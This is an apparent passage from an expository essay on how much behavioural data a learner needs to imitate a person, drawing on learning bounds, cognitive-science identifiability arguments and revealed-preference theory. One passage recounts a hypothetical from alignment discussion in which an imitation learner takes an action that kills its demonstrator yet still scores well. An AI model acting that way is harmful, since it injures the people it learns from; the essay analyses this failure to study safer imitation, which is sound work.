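The guarantee can require far more data than the learner needs. One reason is that K/n averages over the whole run, including the early decisions, when the learner had little or no data. In the example of the childhood coin tosses, suppose the billion questions come up at random, with repeats. After n decisions, the chance that the next question is new is about e^(−n/K). That chance falls to 1% after about 4.6 billion decisions, so the learner's next prediction then has an excess loss of 0.01 bits. The average over the whole run takes 100 billion decisions to fall to 0.01 bits.

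A more important reason is that the learner doesn't have to find the exact policy. The derivation works for every candidate on the list, not just the true one. If a shorter program of L bits predicts Ruth with an average excess loss of r bits, the learner's average excess loss is at most r + L/n. For example, if a program of a million bits were 0.005 bits per decision worse than the truth, the learner's average excess loss would be at most 0.01 bits after 200 million decisions. Reaching that level would take 95 years of Ruth's decisions instead of 48,000. Whether such a program exists is an empirical question, but if it does, the learner benefits without anyone having to know about it in advance.

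There is some reason to think a good approximation could be much smaller than the brain. *How Complex Are Individual Differences* points out that patients who have had one half of the brain removed or disconnected to treat epilepsy typically recover well, though sometimes with side effects. Its other example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human and whose trained network probably takes up about 300 megabytes. If a human brain needed a petabyte (a million gigabytes) and stored its knowledge of Go as efficiently as the network does, a world champion's knowledge of the game would occupy less than 0.00003% of it. The essay says this may be true but would be surprising, partly because comparable expertise visibly changes the size of brain regions, as in London taxi drivers who memorise the city's streets.

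But playing better than a champion is a different task from predicting what that champion will play, because a predictor also has to reproduce the mistakes. A critic in the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?* similarly argues that a system that imitates people has to model a lot that is irrelevant to any practical purpose, such as an image that affects a decision by triggering an old memory, while a system with a goal of its own could ignore such things. The post's author replies that the imitator only has to model people in the situations they will actually be in, and that small errors are more likely to affect quirks than anything important to the task.

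The reply works for the household at the computer, where the tasks are similar from week to week. A quirk that rarely changes what people type adds little to the average loss. The reply is less convincing for a complete model, because nobody knows in advance which quirks would matter in a situation unlike any on record. An old memory of the aunt might have no effect on forty charity forms but then determine where her money goes.

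### What other people's records contribute

So far the learner has started with no prior knowledge and watched only Ruth, so it would have to learn from her behaviour that people get hungry, speak in sentences and avoid walking into walls. It could first learn all this from records of other people.

Suppose that G bits describe what people have in common, and that each person adds D bits of their own. A learner trained on m people together loses at most about G + mD bits more than their true policies would, because it has to learn the common part only once. If G is a billion, D is a million and there are a thousand people, the bound is about 2 billion bits, or 2 million per person instead of a billion. To guarantee an average excess loss of at most 0.01 bits per decision, the learner would need 200 million decisions from each person, again about 95 years' worth.

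Once the learner has learned the common part, it needs only D more bits to model a new person. If D were only the kilobyte (8,000 bits) of facts and test scores that *How Complex Are Individual Differences* describes, 800,000 decisions would be enough, and Ruth could supply them in 139 days. But the true D could be thousands of times larger.

The discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?* describes a way to pool the data. The operators combine every household's interactions into one long history and label each thing a household sees with that household's number. The learner can then use all of the data to work out how people in general behave. To get a response in the style of household 2, the operators put a 2 in front of the question. This avoids the problem of the thousand donors, where a model of the average donor matched nobody.

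Pooling probably helps a great deal, since people have so much in common. The same essay on individual differences cites a finding by Bagrow and colleagues that much of the information in a person's tweets is also present in tweets from accounts they interact with. It also cites an analysis in which a small sample of Facebook posts predicted 13% of the variation in measured IQ and between 9% and 17% of the variation in the main personality traits. These relationships are real but leave most of the differences between people unexplained.

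The saving in data is also smallest for people who are unlike everyone else, because a prior learned from others gives them a low weight, and a low weight means a large D. If Ruth has an unusual moral view that nobody else in the data shares, only her own behaviour can reveal it. Somebody who wanted to consult Ruth in particular, and not just a sensible person, might care most about that view.

### Learners that people can build

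The learner in the theorem takes a weighted average over all possible programs, which no general procedure can calculate. Limiting how long each program may run makes the calculation possible in principle, but there are still far too many candidates. The number of programs, 2^(10^9), has about 300 million digits.

A small K doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the policy from data. Suppose, unrealistically, that Ruth made each choice with an encryption program and a secret key of 256 random bits. The whole policy would have a short description, and the ideal learner would predict her almost perfectly after a few hundred choices, or a few thousand if the program itself were unfamiliar. A learner with realistic computing power would keep losing about one bit per choice however many choices it saw, because nobody can feasibly distinguish the output of good encryption from coin tosses. *Biological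 bounds on requirements for human-level AI* concedes the same point about the genome, that an engineer who knows a human learning algorithm of limited complexity exists still knows almost nothing about how hard it is to find one.

Practical methods also tend to settle on a single candidate, which greatly weakens the guarantee. Suppose N wrong candidates have more prior weight than the true one. A learner that always uses its most probable candidate might make one mistake with each of them. If the true policy has a weight of 2^−K, then N can be close to 2^K, whereas the weighted average has a total excess loss of at most K. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* makes this distinction in an author comment, and another participant suggests that training a neural network is like searching for the single most probable candidate. The frozen policy in *Just Imitate Humans?* is also a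 single candidate.

The *Formal Solution* post calls this worst case "pretty preposterous" in the real world, because almost any observation would rule out many wrong candidates at once. For example, if the learner's first observation were the paragraph the author was writing, at least half of the candidates ranked above the truth would surely have predicted something else. This argument works well for the early stages, when most candidates predict nearly everything badly. Later, the surviving candidates all do well on ordinary observations and differ only in rare situations, so a typical observation eliminates hardly any of them. The author allows that the fast elimination might end, and the other participant replies that if safety depends on how long it lasts, somebody needs to analyse that directly.

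### A person who changes during the recording

At the rates above, the recording takes years at best, and Ruth will change in that time. Her policy covers every history, so it already includes how experience changes her, but the learner can only account for those changes if the experience is recorded. If she quarrels with the food bank's manager on a day when nobody is recording, her next choice will change for a reason that isn't in the learner's data.

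Changes of this kind add to the number of bits the learner has to find out. Suppose Ruth's unrecorded life changes her policy by c unpredictable bits a day. After t days, the guarantee on the average is (K + ct)/n. Since n grows in proportion to t, the guarantee never falls below c divided by the number of decisions per day. At one decision every ten waking seconds, or 5,760 a day, c can't be more than about 58 bits a day if the average is to be guaranteed at 0.01 bits. Landauer's estimate of net memory gain over a lifetime works out at about 55,000 bits a day, so the guarantee would hold only if no more than about one in a thousand of the bits Ruth learns outside the recording affected her policy.

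Nobody knows whether people meet this condition. Most of what Ruth learns in a day, such as where she parked, will be irrelevant to nearly everything she does later, but a single conversation could change how she thinks about charity for the rest of her life.

Recording people also changes them. The discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?* considers a system that usually acts by itself but calls in the real people when it expects to learn something from them. The people remember being called in, but the system's leading models at that point may not account for those memories, in which case they will mispredict what the people do next. Participants in the discussion suggest giving the models a record of which past actions the real people chose. That would supply the missing information, but the people would still have had an experience that the rest of humanity hasn't.

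The learner can also affect the person it is learning from. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, someone gives an extreme example in which the learner's settings exclude the true model from its shortlist and the remaining models agree on an action that kills the demonstrator. The demonstrator then does nothing in response to every question, and the learner soon predicts this perfectly. Its average excess loss would fall towards zero, as the theorem requires. The post's author replies that a suitable setting can make the true model as unlikely to leave the shortlist as anyone wishes. The example still shows that a low average excess loss can mean little when the learner helps to determine which situations it faces.

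### When the errors fall

A guarantee about the total loss doesn't show which decisions the model will get wrong. With K at 10^9 and 10^11 decisions, the learner can lose up to a billion bits more than the true policy. It loses about 20 bits when it assigns a probability of one in a million to something that Ruth was certain to do. It could therefore make about 50 million such errors, or one in every 2,000 decisions, and still average an excess loss of 0.01 bits per decision. These errors would be harmless if they all concerned which tea she drinks, but the model would be useless for the inheritance if they all concerned what she does with large sums of money.

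The average also covers only the situations that the learner has met. Freezing the model is reasonable if later situations come independently from the same source, because the average of the learner's successive predictions then has an expected excess of at most K/n on the next situation too. No such bound holds for situations from a different source. The frozen model could be wrong about every one of them and couldn't improve, whereas the theorem relies on the learner finding out what Ruth did after each prediction. Ortega's result also concerns a setting in which the world sometimes reveals what the target would have done.

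The learner described in the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?* has a guarantee for each individual decision. Before each decision, it calculates its expected information gain from seeing what the people do, and it defers to them if this exceeds a threshold of h bits. When it acts alone, its excess loss is less than h divided by the probability it currently assigns to the true policy. If that probability is 1%, a threshold of 0.0001 bits guarantees an excess below 0.01. But if the probability is still anywhere near its starting value of 2^−K, with K in the billions, a threshold low enough to guarantee anything useful would make the learner defer practically every time.

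A comment on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* explains why this sort of guarantee requires so much data. In its example, a learner has N candidate models, only one of which is right, and faces N decisions that could each be catastrophic. At each decision, a different candidate disagrees with all the others. The one that disagrees is wrong N − 1 times and is the true model once, but the learner can't tell which time that is, so it has to ask the person every time. If the candidates have equal prior weights, the true one has a weight of 1/N, so a weight of 2^−K means 2^K questions. The number of questions needed for a guarantee about every decision therefore grows exponentially with K, whereas for an average guarantee K was the limit on the total loss.

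This is a worst case, and later comments reduce the number of questions by making assumptions about the prior weight of dangerous candidates. The post's learner keeps a shortlist of its most probable candidates and relies on the true one being on it, so that any harmful departure shows up as a disagreement. Where the candidates disagree, the learner underestimates the probability of each action and uses the leftover probability to ask the person what to do. The main theorem states that an event that would have been unlikely with the person in charge throughout also has a limited probability with the learner in charge, and that the questions rapidly become less frequent. According to the post, the limit on the divergence between the learner and the person doesn't shrink to zero, however much data the learner has.

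Such a learner needs the person to be available whenever a question comes up. Ruth could say where to send two million pounds, but the real Ruth couldn't say what she would conclude after a hundred years of thinking with the unlimited computer in Christiano's original proposal.

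## Why behaviour does not settle the process behind it

A learner that had recorded Ruth for years would still have a finite record, and many policies would fit it. More recording can rule out some of those policies, but even her complete policy would not determine the process behind it, because many internal processes could have produced the same policy.

### Machines that nobody can open

Edward Moore studied a simple version of the problem of finite records in his 1956 paper *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*. Each of his machines has a fixed number of internal states. At every step it receives an input, moves to a state that depends on the input and its current state, and gives an output that depends on the new state. An experimenter chooses the inputs and sees the outputs but can't see the machine's internal states.

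Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify a finite-state machine if the experimenter knows nothing else about it. Suppose the experiment lasts 1,000 steps. A different machine could count the steps, give the same outputs as the original for the first 1,000, and give a different output on the next. A longer experiment would reveal the difference, but another machine could count further and match the original throughout that experiment too.

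A known limit on the number of states makes identification possible. Counting to 1,000 takes extra states, so the limit excludes machines that count too far and leaves a finite number of candidates. Moore showed that a long enough experiment can then determine how the machine would respond to any input, provided that the machine can get from any of its states to any other. Without that condition, an early input might push the machine permanently into one group of states, and the experimenter would never see the rest. A limit on the description length of Ruth's policy also makes the number of candidates finite. But a brain that stores a billion bits has 2^(10^9) possible states, so no experiment could work through them.

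Moore also described a four-state machine whose starting state no single experiment can always determine, even though for any two states there is an experiment that tells them apart. Three of the states give the same output. One input sends two of these three to the same new state, and the other input does this to a different pair. So whichever input the experimenter tries first may destroy the information the other would have revealed. With several copies of the machine in the same state, the experimenter could try both. Researchers can do this with a computer model but not with Ruth. Once they ask her what she would do with an inheritance, they can't find out what she would have done if nobody had raised the subject.

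### The combination lock

Even with a known limit, identification can take a very long time. Moore illustrated this with machines that work like combination locks. Suppose a machine reads a stream of bits and, after each one, prints 1 if the last forty bits match a secret code and 0 otherwise. It needs only 41 states, and a table of all its moves and outputs takes fewer than 500 bits.

There are 2^40 possible codes, or about 1.1 × 10^12. Each new bit completes one new string of forty, so the experimenter can test at most one code per bit and may need about that many bits to see a 1. At one bit per second, that would take about 35,000 years. Ordinary behaviour before then is almost no evidence against a lock. A million bits rule out only about a millionth of the codes, which lowers the odds of a lock by about one part in a million.

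This is consistent with the bound in the previous section, where the data needed grew only in proportion to K, because that bound is on average loss. If K is 500 bits for the lock, a learner with a simplicity prior reaches an average excess loss of 0.01 bits after only 50,000 steps by predicting 0 almost every time. If the inputs are random, that prediction is wrong about once in 10^12 steps. When the code does arrive, the learner has given the 1 a tiny probability and loses something like 40 bits, well within the 500-bit limit. Learning what happens in that one rare case still takes the 10^12 trials.

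Ruth could have a disposition of this kind. She might have promised herself years ago that any large inheritance would go to the hospice that nursed her father, in which case neither charity on the forms would get the money. But the lock is a worst case, because a string with 39 correct bits gets the same 0 as any other wrong string. If Ruth faced choices about £500, then £5,000, then £50,000, her answers would probably start to change before the sum reached £2 million. Most human dispositions are probably more gradual than a lock, although a record of ordinary behaviour can't show that all of them are.

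### The lookup table

Suppose now that the whole policy is known. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes an imaginary machine that could converse by teletype for an hour as sensibly as a person. Programmers first list every conversation that could be typed in an hour in which one side's replies all make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what one particular person would say. After each remark from the questioner, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with the whole exchange so far, picks one at random and prints its next line.

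Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers did all the thinking. He was arguing against the view that anything able to converse sensibly is intelligent. If the table held Aunt Bertha's exact probabilities for every reply, the machine would have her policy for an hour of typing without having any of her thoughts.

A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. On that view, the behaviour doesn't really match a person's. Block had already considered one possible mismatch, that a table compiled last year couldn't discuss this week's news. He answered that a person can be intelligent without knowing the news, as Robinson Crusoe was. That answer isn't enough for a copy of Ruth's policy, because the real Ruth reads the news. Her table would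 need a separate entry for every piece of news she might hear.

That makes the table even larger, and the obvious objection is its size. Block cites an estimate of 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words and supposes that 10^15 of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are 10^1500 possible conversations, far too many to store. He replies that his argument only requires the machine to be logically possible. This is a fair reply about the definition of intelligence, but Ruth has a physical brain. A table with one bit for each possible history of yes-or-no questions would fill all 4.7 × 10^14 bits of the synapse estimate in fewer than fifty questions, so Ruth doesn't answer by looking things up in a complete table.

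Size doesn't rule out more compact programs, though. Block describes a computer that predicts what a person will type by calculating the path of every particle in their body, and another that does so by calculating the state of every neuron. Neither needs more memory for a longer conversation, because each solves the same equations again for the next moment. He also suggests combining a fairly small table with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which imitated a psychiatrist by spotting keywords. If someone mentioned their father, it could reply with a question about what else came to mind when they thought of him. This combination wouldn't give perfect answers, but Block points out that bored or distracted people don't either.

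### Weak and strong equivalence

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called a model *weakly equivalent* to a person if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and *strongly equivalent* if it also produces them by the same program. A short reply in an archived online discussion, *Re: Pylyshyn: Against Imagery*, explains that for Pylyshyn the match has to include internal states but not necessarily physiology, since the hardware is irrelevant. A perfect behavioural model of Ruth would therefore be weakly equivalent to her, and a correct process model would be strongly equivalent, even if it ran on silicon.

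To compare programs, a researcher has to know what counts as a single step. For example, an adult may know that 8 × 8 is 64 without working it out, which makes it one step for the adult and several for a child. LibreTexts' *Implementing Architectures* uses the term "functional architecture" for the set of basic operations from which a system builds its procedures, and explains that researchers need behavioural evidence that an operation is basic. Pylyshyn concluded that an operation wasn't basic if a person's beliefs or goals could change how it works.

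*What Is Cognitive Psychology* (Dawson, 2022) covers three kinds of evidence for strong equivalence: how difficulty varies between problems, what errors people make, and what intermediate states they pass through. Suppose Ruth has to work out how many tablets there are in 48 packs of 28. One program adds 28 forty-eight times, and another uses long multiplication. Both get 1,344, and they would agree on any other order. But repeated addition takes about twice as long for 48 packs as for 24, while long multiplication takes about the same time for both. Someone who loses count while adding will be wrong by a multiple of 28, but someone who forgets to carry the 6 when multiplying 8 by 8 will get 1,284. And if a colleague interrupts Ruth to ask how far she has got, she might say 84 if she is adding, a subtotal that never comes up in long multiplication.

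Timing data are good evidence against particular programs, but it is more doubtful that they can ever single out one program, because a model's builder can usually adjust the model's timing.

### Pictures, descriptions and the time they take

Some psychologists thought that people store what they imagine as something like pictures, and others thought that they store it as abstract descriptions. In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, Anderson (1978) argued that no behavioural experiment could decide between these views, because a model's predictions depend on both its form of storage and its processes, and a change in one can compensate for a change in the other.

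Suppose a function f translates every internal picture into a description without losing any distinction between them, and f⁻¹ translates the descriptions back. If the picture model uses a process T to get from one picture to the next, the description model can use

T*(x) = f(T(f⁻¹(x))).

T* recovers the picture from its description, changes it as T would, and translates the result back into a description. Each state of the picture model then has a counterpart in the description model, and a similar construction makes the final responses the same. To match response times as well, the description model has to carry out T* as quickly as the picture model carries out T. Anderson allows this because nobody knew enough about the brain to rule it out.

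The double translation is often unnecessary. In an experiment by Cooper and Shepard, people saw tilted letters and had to say whether each was normal or a mirror image. In Anderson's picture model, the letter is a grid of filled and empty squares that turns in small steps until it is upright. In his description model, it is a list of lines and angles, and each step changes the angles slightly. If each step is 5 degrees and takes 15 milliseconds, a letter tilted by 120 degrees takes 360 milliseconds longer to judge than an upright one in both models.

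A simplicity prior might favour one of the two models, but perhaps not by much. The description model can be written as the picture model's program plus the two translators, so its shortest program is at most that long. Anderson points out that it could be shorter than the picture model's program.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem doesn't support these conclusions. One fallacy he lists is assuming that an invertible function connects the corresponding states of rival theories. If mental pictures lose fine detail while descriptions lose exact positions, nobody can translate between them without loss, and people who use pictures should forget different things from people who use descriptions.

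The freedom to set the speed of every process is another weak point. A description could change an angle by 120 degrees in one step, so the assumption that it changes gradually is there only to fit the data. Anderson answers that this assumption is no more arbitrary than assuming a mental picture turns slowly. He accepts that researchers might eventually use simplicity and efficiency to judge whether people have one form of storage or several, but doubts that they could use them to learn what those forms are like.

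### One at a time or all at once

Psychologists have had similar difficulty finding out whether people deal with several items one after another (serially) or all at once (in parallel), though this question sounds much easier. *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* (Townsend, 1990) reviews their attempts. Suppose Ruth memorises a list of medicines and then has to say whether a particular medicine is on it. If it isn't, she has to check the whole list. In 1966 Saul Sternberg found that response times in tasks like this rose in a straight line with the length of the list, and many psychologists concluded that people check one item at a time.

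But people who work on several items at once may have to divide their effort. The table gives average times in milliseconds for three simple models, each of which takes 40 milliseconds on average to check a single item. In all three, an item's chance of being finished in the next millisecond doesn't depend on how long the check has already taken.

| What Ruth has to finish | One at a time | All at once, with full effort on each | All at once, dividing a fixed amount of effort |
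|---|---|---|---|
| The only item | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Both of two items | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| All of four items | 160 | 83 | 160 |
| Any one of four items | 40 | 10 | 40 |

Sternberg's straight line is evidence against Ruth giving every item her full effort at once, because her times would then rise more and more slowly as items were added, but it is consistent with her dividing her effort among them. With four items, she checks each at a quarter of the speed, but any of the four might finish first, so the average wait for the first is still 40 milliseconds. She then divides her effort among the remaining three, and the average wait for the next is also 40 milliseconds. The whole distribution of times, not just the average, is the same as if she checked one item at a time.

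Townsend argues that researchers can do much better than look for a straight line. In one of the tests he recommends, every item on display is a target, so people can respond as soon as they finish any of them. Serial models predict that extra targets won't change response times, while many parallel models predict faster responses. The experiments he reviews mostly support parallel processing. But as the last row of the table shows, the test can't distinguish serial checking from a model that divides a fixed amount of effort equally. White and colleagues (2026) revisit the test with serial and parallel models that predict errors as well as response times, including parallel models with a fixed capacity.

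Errors can reveal differences that response times do not. If someone interrupts Ruth while she is reading a list of names, at most one name should be half read if she reads them one at a time, but several could be if she reads them all at once. If she reads them all at once and the list has several easily confused names, such as prednisone and prednisolone, an interruption should produce several confusions together, which would be rare in serial reading. This evidence is not decisive either, because a reader who switched rapidly between names would also leave several half read.

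Researchers can also change one part of the task at a time. Suppose Ruth must read two names, and blurring either one adds 30 milliseconds to the time it takes. If she reads them one after the other, blurring both adds 60 milliseconds. If she reads them independently at the same time and needs both to answer, the delays overlap and blurring both adds only 30. But if she reads them at the same time by dividing a fixed amount of effort between them, blurring both again adds 60. Each test rules out a large class of models, but none rules out every rival, so Townsend recommends combining several.

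*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* takes a harsher view, arguing that such evidence, including processing times and verbal reports, is relevant to choosing between computational models only if the types of state in the models correspond to types of brain state. This seems too strong for whole classes of model, since a straight-line increase counts against full effort on each item whatever neurons are doing. The argument is more convincing for models that differ only in the assumed speed of each step, and brain recordings might help to choose between those.

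### Porcelain and computers

Some researchers hope to avoid these problems by building a machine that does what people do, and treating success as evidence that they understand how people do it. Cognitive scientists often call this reverse engineering the mind. Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij (2025) criticise the approach in *Modern Alchemy*. They start with the term's meaning in other fields, which is learning how to make something by studying an example that other people made.

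One of their examples is porcelain. Chinese porcelain was reaching Europe in quantity by the early sixteenth century, and Europeans tried to copy it with glass, soapstone and animal bones. An alchemist in Saxony made true porcelain in 1708, and in 1794 a British potter discovered bone china, which contains ash from cattle bones. A copy of a substance succeeds if it has the relevant properties of the original, and different recipes may achieve this. Their other example is IBM's System/360, a computer that engineers in the Soviet Union and the Eastern Bloc reverse-engineered. A copy of a computer has to carry out the same computation, which it can do on very different hardware.

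Guest and colleagues argue that researchers can't safely apply conclusions from one kind of reverse engineering to the other. They think neuroscientists do this when they infer that an artificial neural network and a brain work the same way because their activity correlates. If the mind is a computer, as these neuroscientists usually assume, similar properties are the wrong test of whether the two work the same way. This criticism seems right. When a network and a brain respond to the same photographs, their activity will correlate to some extent simply because the photographs differ in the same ways for both.

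They also claim that neither kind of reverse engineering can make sense of something that nobody engineered, such as a mind. This is harder to assess. Physiologists worked out how the heart pumps blood although nobody designed it, but Guest and colleagues could reply that this was ordinary science, not reverse engineering. They don't claim that minds are beyond scientific explanation, and they allow that one can explain the mind as a computation without rebuilding it. Their argument also doesn't show that a behavioural model must predict badly. They object to treating a successful imitation as an explanation, an issue that has come up again with Centaur, a model trained on millions of human choices.

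### When the process matters for prediction

Anderson leaned towards thinking that psychologists should look for a model that predicts behaviour in a wide range of situations, without worrying whether other models predict it equally well. He noted that such a model is still testable, and that evidence against it is also evidence against every equivalent model. For someone who only wants predictions, he is right as long as the models really are equivalent.

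In practice, the user has only a record of behaviour, and programs that give the same answers on the recorded cases can give different answers on others, like the two models of Ruth's charity forms. Suppose Ruth's orders have never exceeded 12 packs, and she has always given the right number of tablets. She might be multiplying, or she might have memorised the twelve totals. When an order for 48 packs comes in, she will answer 1,344 if she multiplies, but she will have to stop and think if she memorised the totals. Her response times on the small orders could have helped to predict which would happen.

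Even if we know the process someone uses in familiar situations, they may use a different one in new situations. Townsend reports experiments in which people seemed to compare simple patterns in parallel but complex ones serially. He also warns that in psychology a small change in circumstances rarely leaves the results the same, and sometimes changes the underlying process too. An accurate process model of how Ruth chooses between charities for £20 might therefore not describe how she would think about £2 million.

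The process also matters when the person learns. Suppose 36 of a supplier's last 40 deliveries to Ruth's pharmacy arrived on time. She may keep a tally, which puts reliability at 90%, or a running estimate, also now at 90%, that moves a tenth of the way towards 100% after each on-time delivery and towards 0% after each late one. If she stays with the supplier while her estimate is at least 70%, both processes lead to the same decision today. But if every delivery from now on is late, the running estimate falls below 70% after three deliveries and the tally after twelve. Her complete policy would cover how she responds to such a run of late deliveries, but a record of a reliable supplier contains neither the run nor her response.

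Some changes affect the person's memory or thinking directly. An illness that destroyed Ruth's memory of individual deliveries would leave her opinion of the supplier intact if she had stored it as a single number, but not if she worked it out each time from the deliveries she remembered. A behavioural model trained on healthy people would have little basis for choosing between these predictions. This problem is much worse for the centuries of thinking in Christiano's 2012 proposal.

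Even Block's programmers would have needed some account of the process. To complete the table, they had to decide how Aunt Bertha would reply to remarks nobody had ever made to her. Block suggests they could work this out from a psychological or physiological theory of Aunt Bertha.

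## What choices reveal about preferences

To spend the inheritance as Ruth would want, someone would need to know what she prefers, though they might not care how she reaches her decisions. Economists have spent decades studying how to infer preferences from choices, and their results are encouraging as long as the chooser is consistent.

### A consistent chooser

Suppose Ruth gives £100 a month through a website that sells food parcels for local families and appointments at the clinic abroad. In January a parcel costs £10 and an appointment costs £20, and she buys 2 parcels and 4 appointments. In February the two prices swap, and she buys 4 parcels and 2 appointments.

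February's basket would have cost only £80 in January. If Ruth always wants more of both things, her January choice shows that she prefers January's basket. But January's basket would have cost only £80 in February, so by the same reasoning she prefers February's. No consistent preference for more of both can explain the two purchases.

A *utility function* gives every basket a number, and a consistent chooser buys the affordable basket with the highest number. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that some utility function that rises with every good fits a finite list of purchases if and only if the list contains no loop like Ruth's. In a loop, the chooser buys A when she could afford B, B when she could afford C, and so on back to A, and at least one of the baskets she rejects is cheaper than the one she buys instead.

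Suppose Ruth had instead bought 8 parcels and 1 appointment in January, and 1 parcel and 8 appointments in February. Each basket would have cost £170 in the other month, so there is no loop. With a parcels and b appointments, the function a^(2/3) + b^(2/3) fits both purchases and gives both baskets a score of 5. Functions that rank either basket higher also fit, because Ruth could never afford one basket when she chose the other. Afriat's theorem also implies that if any increasing function fits a record like this, so does one with diminishing returns, where each extra parcel adds no more than the last. Such a record therefore cannot refute the assumption of diminishing returns.

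### How many choices a theory can always fit

Fitting past purchases is easier than predicting new ones. In 2006, Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra used learning theory to study prediction from past purchases. They found that assuming only that a shopper is consistent leaves too many possible patterns of choice for any number of purchases to guarantee good predictions, although some narrower classes of shoppers are learnable.

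The usual measure of this flexibility is the *VC dimension*, named after the mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the number of questions in the longest questionnaire for which the theory can fit every possible set of answers. Suppose a theory holds that Ruth has one ideal temperature for the pharmacy and always chooses the setting closer to it. If she is offered 18 or 20 degrees, the theory can explain either answer. If she is also offered 21 or 23, it can't explain her choosing 18 and then 23, because the first choice puts her ideal below 19 and the second puts it above 22. Every other pair of questions also has some combination of answers that the theory can't explain, so its VC dimension is 1.

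A theory that only requires Ruth to rank all temperatures consistently has an infinite VC dimension. If a hundred questions involve two hundred different temperatures, then whatever answers she gives, some ranking will fit them.

In *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, Basu and Echenique (2020) calculate the VC dimension of three theories about choices with uncertain results. In expected utility theory, a person gives each possible outcome a probability and chooses the option with the highest average payoff. The other two exist because people often violate the first. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, which suggests that they think black is less likely. But they also prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow", which suggests the opposite.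 They seem to dislike bets whose odds they don't know.

Choquet expected utility allows for this by giving every set of outcomes its own weight, so the weight of "black or yellow" need not equal the weight of "black" plus the weight of "yellow". In max–min expected utility, the person considers a range of possible probabilities and judges each option by its lowest average payoff within that range. The table shows the VC dimension of each theory.

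| Theory | 10 possible outcomes | 20 possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | About 10 | About 20 |
| Choquet expected utility | 252 to 1,025 | 184,756 to 1,048,577 |
| Max–min expected utility | No limit | No limit |

The figure of 252 is the number of ways to pick five outcomes out of ten. For each set of five, Ruth chooses between a ticket that pays £1 if one of those outcomes happens and 50p for certain. Choquet theory can give each set of five a weight above or below a half without affecting the others, so it fits any answers to all 252 questions. Max–min theory is even more flexible, because its range of probabilities can have any number of corners. Basu and Echenique point out that limiting the number of corners makes the VC dimension finite. All these figures take money at face value, and they would be higher if Ruth's value for each extra pound also had to be estimated.

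Basu and Echenique describe a sceptical journal editor who receives an experiment that supports one of these theories. If the experiment has ten outcomes and 200 questions, the editor should worry that the experimenter chose questions whose answers Choquet theory was bound to fit. The same 200 questions would be a real test of expected utility theory, which can't fit every possible set of answers to as few as 11 questions.

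The VC dimension also determines how many choices a learner needs. If d is the VC dimension, ε the error rate the user will accept and δ the acceptable chance of exceeding it, the learner needs about

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε

choices, up to a constant factor. The bound for a fixed list of 2^K candidates had the same form, with K ln 2 in place of d. Such a list has a VC dimension of at most K, because fitting every possible set of answers to K + 1 questions would take more candidates than the list contains.

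With twenty outcomes, an error rate of 1% and a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the formula gives about 3,400 choices for expected utility theory. Ruth could make those in a day if she made one every ten seconds while awake. Choquet theory requires at least 18 million, which would take her almost nine years at the same rate, and no number of choices is enough for max–min theory.

Restricting a theory can greatly reduce these numbers. *Learning Time Dependent Choice* (2018) considers people who choose between streams of payments on T different dates. If the theory can give each date any weight, its VC dimension is between T − 1 and T + 1. If the weights are instead polynomials in a single unknown number, the VC dimension grows only with the logarithm of the highest power. Ordinary compound discounting meets this restriction because it weights each payment by the discount factor raised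 to the power of the delay. The reduction is useful only if the restriction is true of the person being modelled.

### From good predictions to the right preference

A learner can predict most of Ruth's choices and still be wrong about her preferences among options the questions rarely cover. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019) study when the estimate gets close to her true preference over all the options. Some restriction on the possible preferences is unavoidable, because someone indifferent between all the options could have made any set of choices.

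One of their examples can be put in terms of money. Suppose Ruth always prefers more money to less, for sums between nothing and £1 million, and a researcher asks her about many pairs of sums but never about getting nothing. According to a rival theory, she likes getting nothing as much as £1 million, but as the sum increases from nothing, her liking falls steeply to a low point at some tiny sum and then rises steadily. If the low point is below every sum the researcher mentioned, the rival theory fits all her answers. Asking about smaller sums doesn't help, because another rival theory has a low point at a still smaller sum.

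*Preference Identification* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, argues that this problem is general. Even if an infinite list of choices would determine a preference perfectly, a large finite list may not approximate it well.

The researcher can solve this problem by excluding such rivals in advance, for example by assuming that each extra pound adds between a certain minimum and a certain maximum to Ruth's utility. Chambers and colleagues prove that every preference that fits the record then converges on the true one, provided that the questions eventually come close to every option and compare all the options they use. The set of possible preferences must also exclude broad regions of indifference.

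The result extends to a person who makes mistakes. The learner picks the preference that contradicts the fewest of that person's choices. This doesn't require knowing how often she makes mistakes, or on which questions, as long as she is more likely than not to follow her preference on every question where she has one.

The amount of data needed depends heavily on how reliably Ruth's choices follow her true preference. Suppose the alternative that is hardest to rule out disagrees with her true preference on 10% of questions. If she follows her preference 90% of the time on those questions, it matches her choices 8 percentage points more often than the alternative does across all questions (0.1 × (0.9 − 0.1)). If she follows it only 60% of the time, the gap is 2 points. The data needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so she would have to answer 16 times as many questions in the second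 case.

Forced choices also hide the difference between a weak preference and no preference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a chooser who may decline to pick when two options are too similar in value for her to tell apart. It distinguishes her from a chooser whose utility functions disagree. Ruth might judge the charities both by loyalty to her neighbours and by lives saved, with no way to trade one against the other. Declining would look the same in both cases, but a large enough improvement to one option should settle the first case and might not settle the second.

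The most demanding of these conditions is that Ruth is right more often than not on every question. If she consistently underestimates how much a pound buys abroad, she may choose the food bank 90% of the time even though the clinic would serve her preferences better. The learner then converges on the wrong preference, and more data makes the error harder to notice.

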